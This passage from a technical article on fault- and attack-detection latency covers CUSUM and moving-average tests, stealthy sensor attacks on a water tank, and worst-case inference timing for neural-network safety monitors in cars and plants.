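The reset at zero prevents long detection delays. In normal operation the log-likelihood ratio averages −0.5, so without the reset the sum would fall to about −1,800 in an hour. A fault that started then would take another hour just to bring the sum back to zero.

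According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, a detector meets the false-alarm requirement if b is the logarithm of the required mean number of readings between false alarms. For the tank, b is ln 2,592,000, or about 14.8. The detector then raises an alarm only when some recent run of readings is at least 2.6 million times more probable with the fault than without it. This standard is demanding, but there are 2.6 million readings a month, and noise could resemble a fault at any of them.

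### Lorden's criterion and the delay law

A detector's average delay depends on what happened before the fault. If noise has already pushed the running sum up to 5, a fault that starts at that moment has a head start. Gary Lorden removed this element of luck by judging each detector on its worst case:

$$\sup_{n}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}_n\left[(T-n)^+ \mid X_1,\dots,X_{n-1}\right]$$

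T is the reading at which the alarm comes, n is the first faulty reading, and the X's are the readings before n. The expectation averages the delay over the noise after onset, and the superscript plus counts an alarm before onset as zero delay. The "ess sup" takes the worst case over histories of earlier readings, and the outer "sup" takes the worst case over onset times. Lorden's problem is to minimise this quantity while keeping the mean time between false alarms above a set value.

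The CUSUM's average detection delay is longest when the data before the fault leave its running sum at zero. Engineers can therefore estimate the worst-case average delay by simulating only faults that begin when the sum is at zero.

Lorden showed in 1971 that the CUSUM approaches the best possible result as false alarms become rarer, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of his work. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal for Lorden's problem, a theorem restated in *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012). *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes that this holds at every fixed limit on false alarms. No other algorithm, neural or otherwise, can achieve a smaller worst-case average detection delay from the same readings under the same limit. The theorem assumes independent readings and exact knowledge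 of their distributions before and after the change, and the second assumption rarely holds for errors in learned components.

The smallest achievable average follows a simple law:

$$\text{mean delay in samples} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D(f_1\,\|\,f_0)}$$

Here γ is the mean number of samples between false alarms, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much faulty data differ from normal data. D equals the average log-likelihood ratio per sample while the fault is present. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to language-model errors, explains that each faulty sample supplies D units of evidence on average and the false-alarm limit requires ln γ units before the alarm, so the delay is ln γ / D samples. The law is first-order, which means that the ratio of the true delay to the formula's value approaches one as γ grows. At moderate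 values of γ, the formula may be off by a few samples.

For Gaussian noise with a mean shift of δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2, so the tank's law is

$$\text{mean delay} \approx \frac{14.8}{\delta^2/2} \approx \frac{29.5}{\delta^2}\ \text{seconds}$$

The fastest fault takes 30 seconds to detect on average, half of the 60 seconds allowed.

Because the delay depends on the false-alarm rate only through a logarithm, making false alarms rarer adds little delay. At δ = 1, one false alarm a day would give a mean delay of about 23 seconds, and one a year would give about 35. The quality of the evidence matters much more. A flow meter with half the noise would double δ and cut the delay from 30 seconds to about seven. In the language-model study, the 33 measurements per token (the word fragment the model produces at each step) supply an estimated 3.5 units of evidence, seven times as much as one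 reading from the tank. The law then gives a minimum delay of little more than one token, but this figure is rough because the law is a limit meant for long delays.

### Slow faults and the level switch

The detection delay grows as 1/δ², but the time before overflow grows only as 1/δ, so a fault at half the top speed takes four times as long to detect, while the tank takes only twice as long to overflow. The table compares the two times with a simpler safeguard, a float switch at 0.95 m that is independent of the level sensor. All times are in seconds from the start of the fault, when the level is 0.80 m.

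| δ | Detection deadline | Mean CUSUM delay | Float switch trips | Tank overflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 75 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 103 | 60 | 107 | 143 |
| 0.5 | 160 | 118 | 150 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 293 | 328 | 250 | 333 |
| 0.25 | 360 | 473 | 300 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 960 | 2,954 | 750 | 1,000 |

The average CUSUM alarm comes after the deadline when δ is below about 0.34, and after the tank has overflowed when δ is below about 0.30. At a tenth of the top speed, the liquid takes almost 17 minutes to reach the brim, but the CUSUM takes 49 minutes to raise an alarm.

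Even these delays are optimistic, because they assume a CUSUM tuned to the exact size of each fault. A single CUSUM tuned to δ = 1 subtracts half a standard deviation from every reading. A fault with δ = 0.5 adds the same amount back, so the running sum has no upward trend and reaches the threshold only by chance, after roughly 250 seconds on average. Detection is generally even harder without a model of faulty data.

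The float switch is better suited to slow faults than the CUSUM. It trips with 50 mm of height remaining, and the valve and the margin need 40 seconds, so it is in time for any rise of up to 1.25 mm/s, or δ = 0.625. The switch needs no statistics, and this limit does not depend on the level at which the fault began. For slower faults, it also trips before the average CUSUM alarm, by almost three minutes at δ = 0.25. The CUSUM is needed only for the faster faults, where its delay is short.

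A switch at 0.92 m would cover the whole fault class, catching the fastest fault exactly at the deadline. It would reduce the usable height by 3 cm, because any ordinary surge that reached the switch would shut the inlet. If the operators can spare that height, the lower switch is the better safeguard and the statistical detector is unnecessary for this hazard. But some hazards have no quantity that a simple switch can measure. For example, every instrument may read normal during a steering fault until the car is already leaving its lane.

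### From an average delay to a fixed deadline

Some alarms will come much later than the mean, so a mean delay of 30 seconds does not guarantee that every alarm meets a deadline of 60. By the deadline, the fastest fault has produced 60 readings, whose log-likelihood ratios add up to 30 on average, with a standard deviation of 7.7. The CUSUM can miss the deadline only if that total is still below 14.8, so up to 2.5% of alarms for this fault could be late. At δ = 0.5, where the mean delay is 118 seconds and the deadline is 160, up to 20% of alarms could be late by the same calculation.

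Lorden's criterion doesn't rule out such late alarms because it sets no hard limit on the delay. Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues (2017) make this point for satellite navigation in *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection Applied to GNSS*.

Bakhache and Nikiforov proposed a criterion better suited to deadlines in 2000. Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov (2012), in *Sequential Detection of Transient Changes*, developed it for temporary changes and applied their method to monitoring drinking-water networks. The aim is to minimise the worst-case probability of missing a change within a fixed number of samples m:

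$$\min_T\ \sup_{v}\ \Pr\nolimits_v\left(T \ge v+m \mid T \ge v\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sup_{l}\ \Pr\nolimits_\infty\left(l \le T < l+m_\alpha\right) \le \alpha$$

Here v is the first faulty sample and T is again the sample when the alarm sounds. The left-hand side is β from the complete guarantee with a deadline of m samples, for the worst-case fault onset and given no earlier alarm.

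The condition on the right also changes the limit on false alarms, capping the probability of one within any period of m_α samples. The subscript ∞ means that no fault ever occurs. The mean time between false alarms is a poor substitute, since a detector that raised a false alarm within its first minute half the time, and after 60 days the other half, would have a mean of about 30 days.

Egea-Roca and colleagues study a simple test for this criterion, the finite moving average. It adds up the last m log-likelihood ratios, with no reset, and alarms when the total S reaches a threshold h. They set m to the sampling rate multiplied by the required time-to-alert, so the deadline determines how much data the detector uses. They also prove two bounds that an engineer can calculate directly:

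$$\text{false alarm within } m_\alpha \text{ samples} \le 1-\left[\Pr\nolimits_\infty(S<h)\right]^{m_\alpha}, \qquad \text{missed deadline} \le \Pr\nolimits_1(S<h)$$

The subscript 1 means that all m samples are faulty. The second bound holds because, m samples after onset, the window contains only faulty data. If the detector has not raised an alarm by then, the total for that window must be below the threshold.

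For the tank, the finite moving average test averages the last 60 residuals. If we again allow one false alarm in 30 days, the threshold is 4.94 standard deviations of that average. The fastest fault shifts the average by √60, or 7.75, standard deviations. The probability of missing the deadline is therefore at most the probability that a Gaussian variable falls more than 2.80 standard deviations below its mean, which is 0.25%, or one in 400.

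This is ten times better than the CUSUM's figure of 2.5%, although the finite moving average is slower on average, at about 38 seconds for the fastest fault. Part of the difference arises because the CUSUM's bound is loose, not because the test performs worse, but a guarantee has to rest on a provable number. Egea-Roca and colleagues also note that the published bounds for CUSUM-type tests are looser than theirs. In their simulations of disturbances from reflected satellite signals, the finite moving average outperformed the alternatives.

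The operators could lower the tank's bound to a 0.1% chance of a miss by accepting one false alarm a week instead of one in 30 days. If they wanted at most a 1% chance of any false alarm in 30 days, the bound would rise to 2.4%.

Slower faults remain harder to catch, even if the window for each is as long as its own deadline:

| δ | Window and deadline (s) | Upper bound on missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|
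| 1 | 60 | 0.25% |
| 0.75 | 93 | 1.1% |
| 0.625 | 120 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 160 | 8.3% |
| 0.34 | 254 | 32% |

The float switch at 0.95 m covers every fault up to δ = 0.625, so the worst remaining fault is just above that speed, where the bound on the miss probability is 2.8%. In practice, δ isn't known in advance, so a detector would have to run several windows at once and divide the false-alarm allowance among them. With ten windows, the threshold rises from 4.94 to 5.37, and the bounds rise to 0.9% at δ = 1 and about 7% just above δ = 0.625. Covering a wider class of faults therefore increases the miss probability even for the faults that were easiest to detect.

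The finite moving average is practical but has not been proven optimal. Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov (2017), in *Detecting a Suddenly Arriving Dynamic Profile*, derived a version of it by optimising within a restricted family of tests. Moustakides had already proved that Shewhart's single-reading test is optimal when the alarm must come on the first faulty sample. For longer deadlines, *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* derives the exact rule that maximises the probability of a timely alarm averaged over possible onsets. For the worst onset, it proves exact optimality only for one-sample deadlines.

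The exact rule's threshold changes with recent readings, and computing it in advance quickly becomes impractical. With M grid points for each past reading, a window of m samples requires about M^(m−1) stored states, so ten grid points would mean 10⁵⁹ states for the tank. The paper also shows that a constant threshold is nearly as good when false alarms are rare and the window is longer than ln γ/D, the mean delay in the classical law. If the window stays fixed while the false-alarm limit tightens, the probability of a timely alarm may fall towards zero. The classical formula therefore gives a quick feasibility check. If the delay it predicts exceeds the deadline, as it does for the tank when δ is below 0.34, changing the sensor will probably help more than changing the algorithm.

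Two extensions bring the theory closer to real plants. *Sequential detection of transient changes* (Do, Fillatre and Nikiforov, 2015) covers systems whose state evolves over time and applies the results to attacks that steal water from a reservoir. *Sequential detection of an unknown transient change profile* (Nikiforov, 2025) drops the assumption that the designer knows how the fault develops after onset. In the Gaussian case, its tests estimate the fault's shape from the data.

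### Attackers who stay below the threshold

All of these calculations assume that nobody has designed the fault to evade the detector. The stealthy attacks that Escudero and colleagues consider never trigger the alarm, so detection latency has no bound. More data don't help, because the attacker can adapt the false readings to whatever test the operator uses. An and Yang observe more generally that detectors designed for given types of failure can't guarantee detection of arbitrary malicious behaviour (*Secure distributed adaptive optimal coordination of nonlinear cyber-physical systems with attack diagnosis*, 2020).

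A detector in a noisy plant should produce an occasional false alarm, so complete silence can be suspicious. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) therefore considers an attacker who keeps the alarm rate exactly equal to the normal false-alarm rate. In the tank, the attacker would have little need to do this. With one false alarm every 30 days on average, a healthy detector has a 5% chance of staying silent for 90 days, so operators would need about three months of silence to conclude that something was wrong.

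Engineers can sometimes bound the damage that an undetected attacker can do. Suppose an attacker makes the tank's level sensor read lower and lower, and the network responds by letting in more liquid. Leaving noise aside, the true level rises 2 mm for every standard deviation of residual that accumulates. The CUSUM tuned to δ = 1 raises no alarm only if the accumulated residual stays below 14.8 + 0.5t standard deviations after t seconds, so the hidden rise must be less than 29.5 + t millimetres. The attacker therefore needs at least 170 seconds to overflow the tank undetected, compared with 100 seconds at the inlet's full speed.

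The CUSUM thus slows the attack even though it never alarms. The single-reading test would not slow it, because an attacker could hide almost 10 mm/s without exceeding the test's limit, and the inlet can deliver only a fifth of that.

Whether the damage eventually stops growing depends on the plant. Suppose a heated vessel loses a tenth of any excess temperature each minute, and the attacker can add at most 0.5 °C of hidden heating a minute. The excess can't rise above 0.5/0.1 = 5 °C, where losses balance the heating. If the vessel is safe at 5 °C above its set point, this limit protects it even if the attack is never discovered. In a tank, by contrast, added liquid stays until something removes it, so a hidden inflow of any size eventually causes an overflow.

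Murguia and Ruths do this kind of calculation for systems with many interacting variables by computing an ellipsoid that contains the errors a hidden attacker can induce in the controller's estimate of the plant's state. Because Gaussian noise has no maximum, the ellipsoid holds only for noise and attack signals within a chosen probability range. They also show how to redesign the estimator to shrink the ellipsoid. Their method requires a plant that settles on its own, and for unstable plants the reachable error has no limit. The model of Escudero and colleagues has the same restriction if the attacker controls every sensor, because false readings then cancel the estimator's corrections and only the plant's own dynamics can reduce the error.

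An and Yang claim a stronger kind of protection for groups of cooperating machines. They prove that no attack on the machines' reported measurements can both evade their scheme and prevent the group from reaching its goal, and they tested the scheme on simulated underwater vehicles. Again, the guarantee limits what an undetected attack can do, but not how long detection takes. It also assumes that commands are transmitted securely and that the plant has no external disturbances, so it does not solve the problem of attacks whose effects are hidden in noise.

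The damage calculation for the tank assumed that the attacker controls only the level sensor. An attacker who also controls the flow meters can keep the residual at zero and fill the tank at full speed. *Design-Time Quantification of Integrity in Cyber-Physical-Systems* (Rothstein Morris, Murguia and Ochoa, 2017), which uses a water tank as an example, acknowledges that an attacker who controls all sensors and actuators can drive a plant to any state unless independent controls are in place.

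The float switch can serve as such a control if it has its own wiring, closes a separate shut-off valve, and is lowered from 0.95 m to 0.92 m. At its current height, it acts in time only if the level rises no faster than 1.25 mm/s, so an attacker could defeat it by letting the level rise slowly to the switch and then opening the inlet fully. The lowered switch acts in time whatever the attacker does to the network or its sensors, because the size of the inlet pipe limits the rise to 2 mm/s.

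## Sampling, transport and computing time

The tank's detector spent nearly all its time gathering evidence, because it received one noisy reading a second and needed dozens of them. If a fault is obvious in every reading, most of the delay comes from the equipment between the sensor and the alarm. A camera frame that clearly shows a fault still has to reach a processor, a neural network has to analyse it, and later frames often have to confirm the result.

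### From camera frame to alarm

Suppose a camera in a car takes a frame every 33 ms, and a neural network checks each frame for signs that the car is leaving its lane. A frame takes 5 ms to reach the processor, and the network takes 25 ms to analyse it. To limit false alarms, the detector raises an alarm only after three positive frames in a row. The delay is longest if the car starts to leave its lane just after the camera has taken a frame.

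| Stage | Shortest (ms) | Longest (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first frame that shows the fault | 0 | 33 |
| Wait for two more frames | 66 | 66 |
| Transport of the third frame | 5 | 5 |
| Inference on the third frame | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 96 | 129 |

A paper about this detector might report only its runtime of 25 ms. At 130 km/h, the car travels 0.9 m in that time but 4.7 m in 129 ms.

For a frame period P, k consecutive positive frames, transport time τ, queueing time Q and inference time C, the worst case is

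$$D_{\max} = kP + \tau + Q + C$$

According to the formula, halving the inference time would save 12.5 ms. Requiring two positive frames instead of three would save 33 ms but cause more false alarms. Doubling the frame rate would make frames arrive every 16.5 ms, but the network needs 25 ms for each, so the queue would grow without limit unless the detector skipped frames. The saving of almost 50 ms that the formula gives for this change therefore cannot be relied on.

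Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, report an inference latency of 193 microseconds for LATTE, which detects attacks on a car's internal network from patterns across a series of messages. If the evidence of an attack were spread over 20 messages sent 10 ms apart, collecting them would take about a thousand times as long as the inference.

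The 129 ms bound holds only if the network recognises the fault in every frame. If it misses one faulty frame in ten, independently, the first three frames are all positive in only 73% of cases. In the other 27%, the count has to start again and the alarm comes later than the bound. The braking system in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* also waits until it has detected an obstacle consistently across several frames. The paper's formula for response latency adds up network delay, inference and control, but has no separate term for this wait.

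Detectors that analyse blocks of data add another delay. Suppose a vibration monitor needs a full second of faulty data and divides its input into separate one-second blocks. If a fault begins just after a block starts, the monitor must wait for the next block, which ends almost two seconds after the fault began. A monitor that examined the latest second of data every 0.1 seconds would need at most 1.1 seconds. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* describes the same problem in network security, where waiting for a window of traffic data can delay the response to an attack.

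Queueing normally adds no delay in the camera example, because the network finishes each frame before the next one arrives. But if one inference takes 100 ms, three more frames arrive in the meantime. The network then makes up only 8 ms of the delay with each frame, so the next nine frames have to wait. If the detector discards old frames and takes the newest, it catches up almost at once, but it loses two frames that might have confirmed the fault.

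### Unsynchronised clocks

The parts of a control system often run on separate timers. Suppose the car's safety controller checks for an alarm every 50 ms. If the alarm comes just after a check, the controller won't read it for almost 50 ms, and the worst-case delay rises from 129 ms to 179 ms.

In a longer chain, each part that reads its predecessor's output on its own timer can add a delay of up to one timer period. The average wait is half a period, but the longest waits can all occur together, so a bound has to include the sum of all the periods.

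Such bad timing can also persist. Suppose two devices both run every 33 ms, but their clocks differ by 50 parts per million. Their relative timing shifts by 50 microseconds a second, so it takes 11 minutes to pass through every possible alignment. For about a minute in each 11-minute cycle, every transfer between the devices waits at least 30 ms. A one-minute test covers only about a tenth of the alignments and could easily miss the bad ones.

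Engineers can avoid most of these waits by starting each part as soon as the previous one finishes, or by running all parts from a common clock with suitable offsets. The wait for the first camera frame remains, because a fault can begin at any moment.

### Worst-case execution time

The 25 ms in the camera example must also be a worst case. A program's worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest it can take on a given processor. Static analysis calculates an upper bound on this time without running the program. The analysis tool uses the compiled code, the maximum number of repetitions of each loop and a model of the processor to find the slowest path through the program. If the model is correct, no input can make the program run longer than the bound. The bound may be far above any time that occurs in practice, because the tool has to assume the slowest case wherever it can't predict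 the processor's behaviour.

Neural networks suit this method in one respect, because the size of each layer fixes the number of loop repetitions, but the software that normally runs them is unsuitable. *NeuroCodeBench* (2023), a collection of test problems for software verification, uses tools that convert a network into standalone C code. It avoids the popular libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow because their mixture of languages and interpreted code is too opaque for automated verification.

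The alternative to static analysis is to run the program many times, record the longest time and add a margin. This works on any processor, but it can't show that the slowest case occurred during the test. For example, if one run in ten is unusually slow, there is a 35% chance that ten runs will include no slow run.

Extreme-value statistics can extend such measurements to rarer delays. One common method considers only the runs that exceed a high threshold u, and fits a curve to the amount y by which they exceed it:

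$$\Pr(\text{time} > u+y \mid \text{time} > u) \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here σ sets the scale of the excess, and ξ determines how quickly very long times become rare. As ξ approaches zero, the curve approaches the exponential $e^{-y/\sigma}$.

Suppose one inference in 1,000 takes longer than 30 ms, and these slow runs exceed 30 ms by 1 ms on average. The time that only one run in a billion exceeds, which is about one run a year for a camera taking a frame every 33 ms, is then 44 ms if ξ = 0 and 89 ms if ξ = 0.2. Even 100 slow runs, which take about 100,000 runs to collect, would barely be enough to distinguish these two values of ξ.

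The method also assumes that the processor will behave in service as it did in the test, and that slow runs don't cluster too strongly. If the processor slows down when it overheats but never overheated during the test, no curve fitted to the measurements will predict the delay.

### Why graphics processors are hard to bound

A fixed network's runtime varies considerably in practice, even though the network usually performs the same number of operations on every image of a given size. In *MLPerf Automotive*, Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025) timed an object-detection network called SSD on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. Across test runs on real road images, the mean latency was 73 to 76 ms and the 99.9th percentile was 102 to 105 ms, about 40% higher. The researchers expected some variation because they used a shared server rather than automotive hardware.

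Much of this variation comes from waiting for memory. A network repeatedly moves its weights and intermediate results between the memory and the arithmetic units. When other programs use the same memory at the same time, each has to wait for the others, even though its own operations haven't changed. The chip may also slow its clock when it gets hot.

A graphics processor divides its work among thousands of small computing units, and manufacturers often don't publish how the hardware schedules that work. Without this information, a static-analysis tool has no reliable model of the processor, and it would have to assume such unfavourable scheduling that its bound on computing time might be too high to be useful. Some object detectors also need extra processing for each object they find, so an image of a crowded street can take longer to process than one of an empty road.

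Cars often run several networks on one graphics processor, which increases competition for memory and computing time. Ranjbar and colleagues describe a way to divide a limited processor budget among networks that estimate different quantities, such as a car's position and heading. The method uses larger networks for the quantities whose errors most affect safety, and smaller ones for the rest. In simulated races, this kept the car closer to its intended path than a poor division of a larger budget. The method can reduce the processor's load, but does not bound the delay when several networks access memory at once.

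### Code and hardware with predictable timing

ACETONE, a code generator for aircraft systems, turns trained neural networks into plain C code, which makes them easier to analyse. Its first version used a single processor core, which made large networks slow. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to several cores. The generator assigns each layer to a core and sets the running order in advance. A layer runs to completion once it has started, and the cores exchange results through reserved areas of shared memory. The researchers calculate the overall time bound by adding up the layers' worst-case times, using the slowest core's total wherever cores must wait for one another.

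For a network based on GoogLeNet, an image-recognition design, using four cores instead of one lowered the bound by only 8%, from 29.0 billion processor cycles to 26.8 billion. Two large early layers account for 83% of the single-core total, and the schedule does not divide them between cores. In the part with parallel branches, the bound fell by 46%.

The researchers also ran the code on a real four-core chip. The overall gain was again 8%, but the part with parallel branches ran only 31% faster, because cores sometimes had to wait before they could overwrite shared data. Testing can easily miss a slow run. In these measurements, one layer took about 500,000 cycles in nine of ten runs and much longer in the other.

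These results do not yet prove a time limit for that chip. The analysis tool, OTAWA, had no model of the chip, so the researchers calculated the bounds for a different ARM processor and could not compare them with the measurements. They also did not study memory interference between cores in detail, and used a safety margin to account for it instead. The bound fails if other cores can delay memory access by more than that margin.

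The bound of 26.8 billion cycles is also long. It takes about 27 seconds at a billion cycles a second, which might be acceptable for a tank with a 60-second deadline, but not for a car. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues present multi-core processors as a quick solution for small and medium-sized networks, because the aircraft industry isn't yet ready to use dedicated accelerators.

A time-predictable accelerator addresses the problem in hardware. It can replace automatic caches with memory that the software fills on a fixed timetable, so that each transfer and calculation happens at a known time. Such a chip may sit idle until its next scheduled step, which makes it slower on average than an ordinary accelerator with the same computing capacity. If it shares its connection to main memory with other devices, its timing is only as predictable as that connection.

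### The slowest result in a thousand

For most automotive hardware, buyers have latency measurements rather than proven bounds. MLPerf Automotive, a public benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is meant to make those measurements comparable. For its driving tasks, it reports the 99.9th-percentile latency, the time within which 999 out of 1,000 results arrive.

Shojaei and colleagues chose the 99.9th percentile as a compromise. It is high enough to capture irregular delays that an average would hide, and stricter than earlier benchmarks of the same kind. Testing at this percentile takes about a day, whereas a higher one would require many more samples and take weeks. For its language-model task, an in-car assistant, the benchmark uses the 90th percentile because the assistant is not safety-critical. One answer in ten may therefore be slower than the reported latency, so that figure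 would be a poor basis for using the same model as a safety detector.

The benchmark's Single Stream test sends each image only after the system has finished the previous one, so no queue can form. A 100 ms delay therefore produces one slow result, whereas in the camera example it would also hold up nine later frames. The Constant Stream test sends images at a fixed rate, which is closer to how a camera works.

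Even if 99.9% of results arrive within the limit, continuous operation still produces many late ones. A camera that takes a frame every 33 ms produces about 109,000 frames an hour, so about 109 of them may exceed the limit. The 99.9% figure also doesn't measure how late those results are, and each could take a minute without changing it.

Emergencies are also too rare to affect the percentile. If only one frame in 10,000 shows a developing accident, the system could be late on all of those frames and still meet its 99.9% limit. This could happen if accidents are most likely in crowded scenes and those scenes take longer to process. Reporting latency separately for crowded scenes would be a better test.

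The benchmark loads its images into memory before timing begins. This is reasonable for comparing processors, but the result leaves out delays from the camera, transport and any confirmation over several frames. It can therefore provide only the inference time in the latency sum.

### Inference on remote computers

A remote data centre may have much faster processors than a car, but it adds a network delay. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* argues that the exchange can still be worthwhile. If a processor needs τ seconds per frame and receives F frames a second, the paper estimates the average time including queueing as

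$$\frac{\tau}{1-F\tau}$$

At 30 frames a second, a car's computer that needs 25 ms per frame would take 100 ms on average to respond. A remote computer that needs 5 ms per frame would take about 6 ms. By this calculation, the remote computer responds sooner if the network's round trip takes less than 94 ms.

However, the formula comes from a queueing model with random arrivals and random processing times. If frames arrive regularly and inference always takes 25 ms, no queue forms on the car's computer. The remote computer is then 20 ms faster per frame, so it returns results sooner only if the round trip takes less than 20 ms. With a round trip of 30 ms, the formula favors the remote computer, but the calculation with fixed times favors the local one. So the paper's case for remote inference is strongest when the local computer is overloaded or its processing time varies widely.

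Neither calculation gives a worst case. The paper rejects designing for worst-case latency throughout, because doing so may force engineers to use a less accurate model that performs worse in ordinary conditions. But good average performance can't make up for a late alarm. A lost connection can delay an answer indefinitely, so a safeguard that depends on a remote computer needs a local fallback.

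A hybrid design described by Ranjbar and colleagues uses a small network in the vehicle for quick but less accurate estimates and a larger remote network for better ones that arrive later. The controller combines the estimates, accounting for their different delays and errors. For a safeguard, the local network would have to meet the detection deadline alone, and the remote one could add accuracy when its estimates arrive in time.

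### Language models as detectors

A language model's response time varies even on a dedicated processor, because it reads inputs of different lengths and generates its answer one token at a time. Suppose a model takes 300 ms to produce its first token and 20 ms for each one after that. An 11-token verdict takes 0.5 seconds, while a 201-token explanation takes 4.3 seconds, so it is better to raise the alarm before generating an explanation. Limits on input and output length bound the amount of work, but not the response time on a shared server, which may be busy with other requests.

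Karras and colleagues recommend a hybrid design for infrastructure with a 500 ms limit, in which fast rules handle 85 to 90% of events and a language model analyses the rest. The review describes its recommendations as based on evidence from the studies it covers, but the passages that make this claim cite no study, standard or plant requirement for the 500 ms limit. An earlier passage gives a different target of under 200 ms for 90% of events, also without a citation. That passage leaves 10% of events for the language model in one sentence and 15% in another.

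The review's measurements support one part of the argument, that not every event should go through a language model. Language models averaged 400 to 700 ms per alert on local graphics processors and 1,200 to 1,800 ms through cloud services, so processing alone would often exceed a 500 ms limit.

They don't show that the hybrid design meets the limit. Suppose the rules take 10 ms and the language model takes 550 ms for the 15% of events it receives. The average is only 91 ms, but every event sent to the language model is late. These are also the ambiguous events, where a new kind of attack is most likely to appear. An attacker could create many of them to overload the language model.

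The review also reports that language models reduced processing time per alert by 31 to 39% compared with baselines such as rule-based systems and traditional classifiers. If that were true of simple rules, there would be little reason to run them first for speed, so the review's evidence is inconsistent on this point. Combining fast rules with selective language-model analysis is sensible engineering, but the 500 ms requirement should not be treated as an established fact about infrastructure, because deadlines vary from 200 ms for the BMW switch-over to 60 seconds for the tank.

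The hybrid works better if the rules raise an alarm for every ambiguous event and the language model can only cancel alarms. The model's delay then prolongs false alarms but doesn't hold up real ones. This is practical only if the plant can tolerate a brief precautionary response.

### Timeouts

Engineers who can't bound a detector's computing time can still limit how long the system waits for it by using a watchdog, a simple independent timer that raises an alarm if an answer does not arrive in time. In the camera example, suppose the timer starts when a frame reaches the processor, so that it also covers queueing. With a timeout of W milliseconds, a fault visible in every frame leads to an alarm within 33 + 66 + 5 + W milliseconds. Either the network recognises the fault in three frames in time, or the watchdog raises the alarm first.

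Under this guarantee, every slow answer triggers a false alarm. The table uses the two extreme-value curves from the earlier example, in which one inference in 1,000 takes longer than 30 ms.

| Timeout (ms) | Longest detection latency (ms) | False alarms if ξ = 0 | False alarms if ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 134 | 109 an hour | 109 an hour |
| 41 | 145 | about 1 a month | 3 or 4 a day |
| 64 | 168 | practically none | about 1 a month |

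A timeout at the 99.9th percentile would make the car unusable. Adding 11 ms might solve the problem or might leave several false alarms a day, depending on how quickly answers become rarer as response time increases. The maximum latency is guaranteed either way, so an error in the statistical estimate affects how often the car stops unnecessarily, but not how long a real fault can go without an alarm.

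Engineers could reduce false alarms by having the watchdog wait for three late answers in a row. With a 30 ms timeout and independent delays, false alarms would then occur about once a year. But delays often aren't independent. If the detector processes every frame in order, a single 100 ms inference also makes the next eight answers late, and the watchdog raises a false alarm anyway. Discarding old frames prevents this, but waiting for three late answers still adds at least 66 ms to the guaranteed latency.

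The watchdog needs its own clock, and it must check that each answer belongs to a recent frame. Otherwise a frozen camera could keep sending the same image, and the network would keep analysing it on time. Even with this check, a timeout protects only against late answers. If the network wrongly reports, on time, that the car is safely in its lane, the watchdog will not trigger.

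## Detecting when a learned component has stopped being reliable

A neural network can give a wrong answer on time while every sensor and processor works perfectly. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer et al., 2025) describes a motor controller in which this could happen. Instead of a position sensor, the controller uses a network that estimates the rotor angle it needs from the motor's currents and voltages. While a sensor usually fails because a part breaks, the network can fail because its training data left out some operating condition, and according to the paper, such weaknesses often have no clear deterministic cause.

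A wrong output may look normal. An estimate that is 60 degrees off is still a possible rotor angle, so a check for impossible values won't catch it.

The tank's CUSUM test needed a description of the faulty data, which its designers could calculate because they knew how a stuck sensor would shift the residual. Nobody can list in advance every input that a network will mishandle, so most detectors for learned components, called out-of-distribution detectors, model only normal data and raise an alarm when new data look different. Because they detect unusual inputs rather than errors, they can raise an alarm for a harmless input and miss an ordinary-looking one that the network mishandles.

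### What the detectors measure

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Engineers train it on normal data, so it should rebuild normal inputs well and unusual ones badly, and they use the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. Computing the score takes one pass through the network per input, or several if the detector generates random variants of each input. Some autoencoders also rebuild unusual inputs well, so the detector may never raise an alarm for those inputs, even on a fast processor.

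Other detectors convert each input into a point in a feature space and measure its distance from the normal data. This computation can be very quick, but if the features describe a window of recent data, such as its trend or variability, the detector also has to wait until enough faulty readings have entered that window.

Uncertainty estimates often come from an ensemble, which is a group of networks trained on different samples of the same data. Their answers tend to differ on inputs unlike those in the training data. Five networks take about five times as long to run as one unless they run in parallel. Comparing their answers also won't reveal a mistake that all five make.

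A learned dynamics model predicts the plant's next state from its present state and the controller's command. The detector compares this prediction with the next measurement, so it must wait at least one sampling period, but it can catch faults that leave every individual reading plausible. For example, a reactor thermometer might be stuck at a normal temperature. When there is too little coolant, the model predicts a rise that the thermometer doesn't show. In a slow plant, the difference after one step may be smaller than the noise, in which case the detector needs many steps.

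### Conformal p-values and martingales

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, combined such scores with a statistical test and tried the resulting detector in a control loop. Their main example is an emergency braking system in a driving simulator. One network uses camera images to estimate the distance to a stopped car, and a second learned component controls the brake. The training images had rain levels between 0 and 20 on the simulator's scale of 100. In one run with heavier rain, the distance estimate was off by almost 11 m, and the vehicle hit the stopped car.

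The detector first converts each image's score into a p-value. The researchers computed scores for 2,040 normal images in advance, and a new image's p-value is the fraction of those scores that are at least as high as its own. If 51 of the stored scores are at least as high, the p-value is 51/2,040 = 0.025. Normal images produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a run of small p-values suggests something has changed.

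A martingale then combines the p-values into one measure of evidence. Its basic form, for a chosen ε between 0 and 1, is

$$M = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \epsilon\, p_i^{\,\epsilon-1}$$

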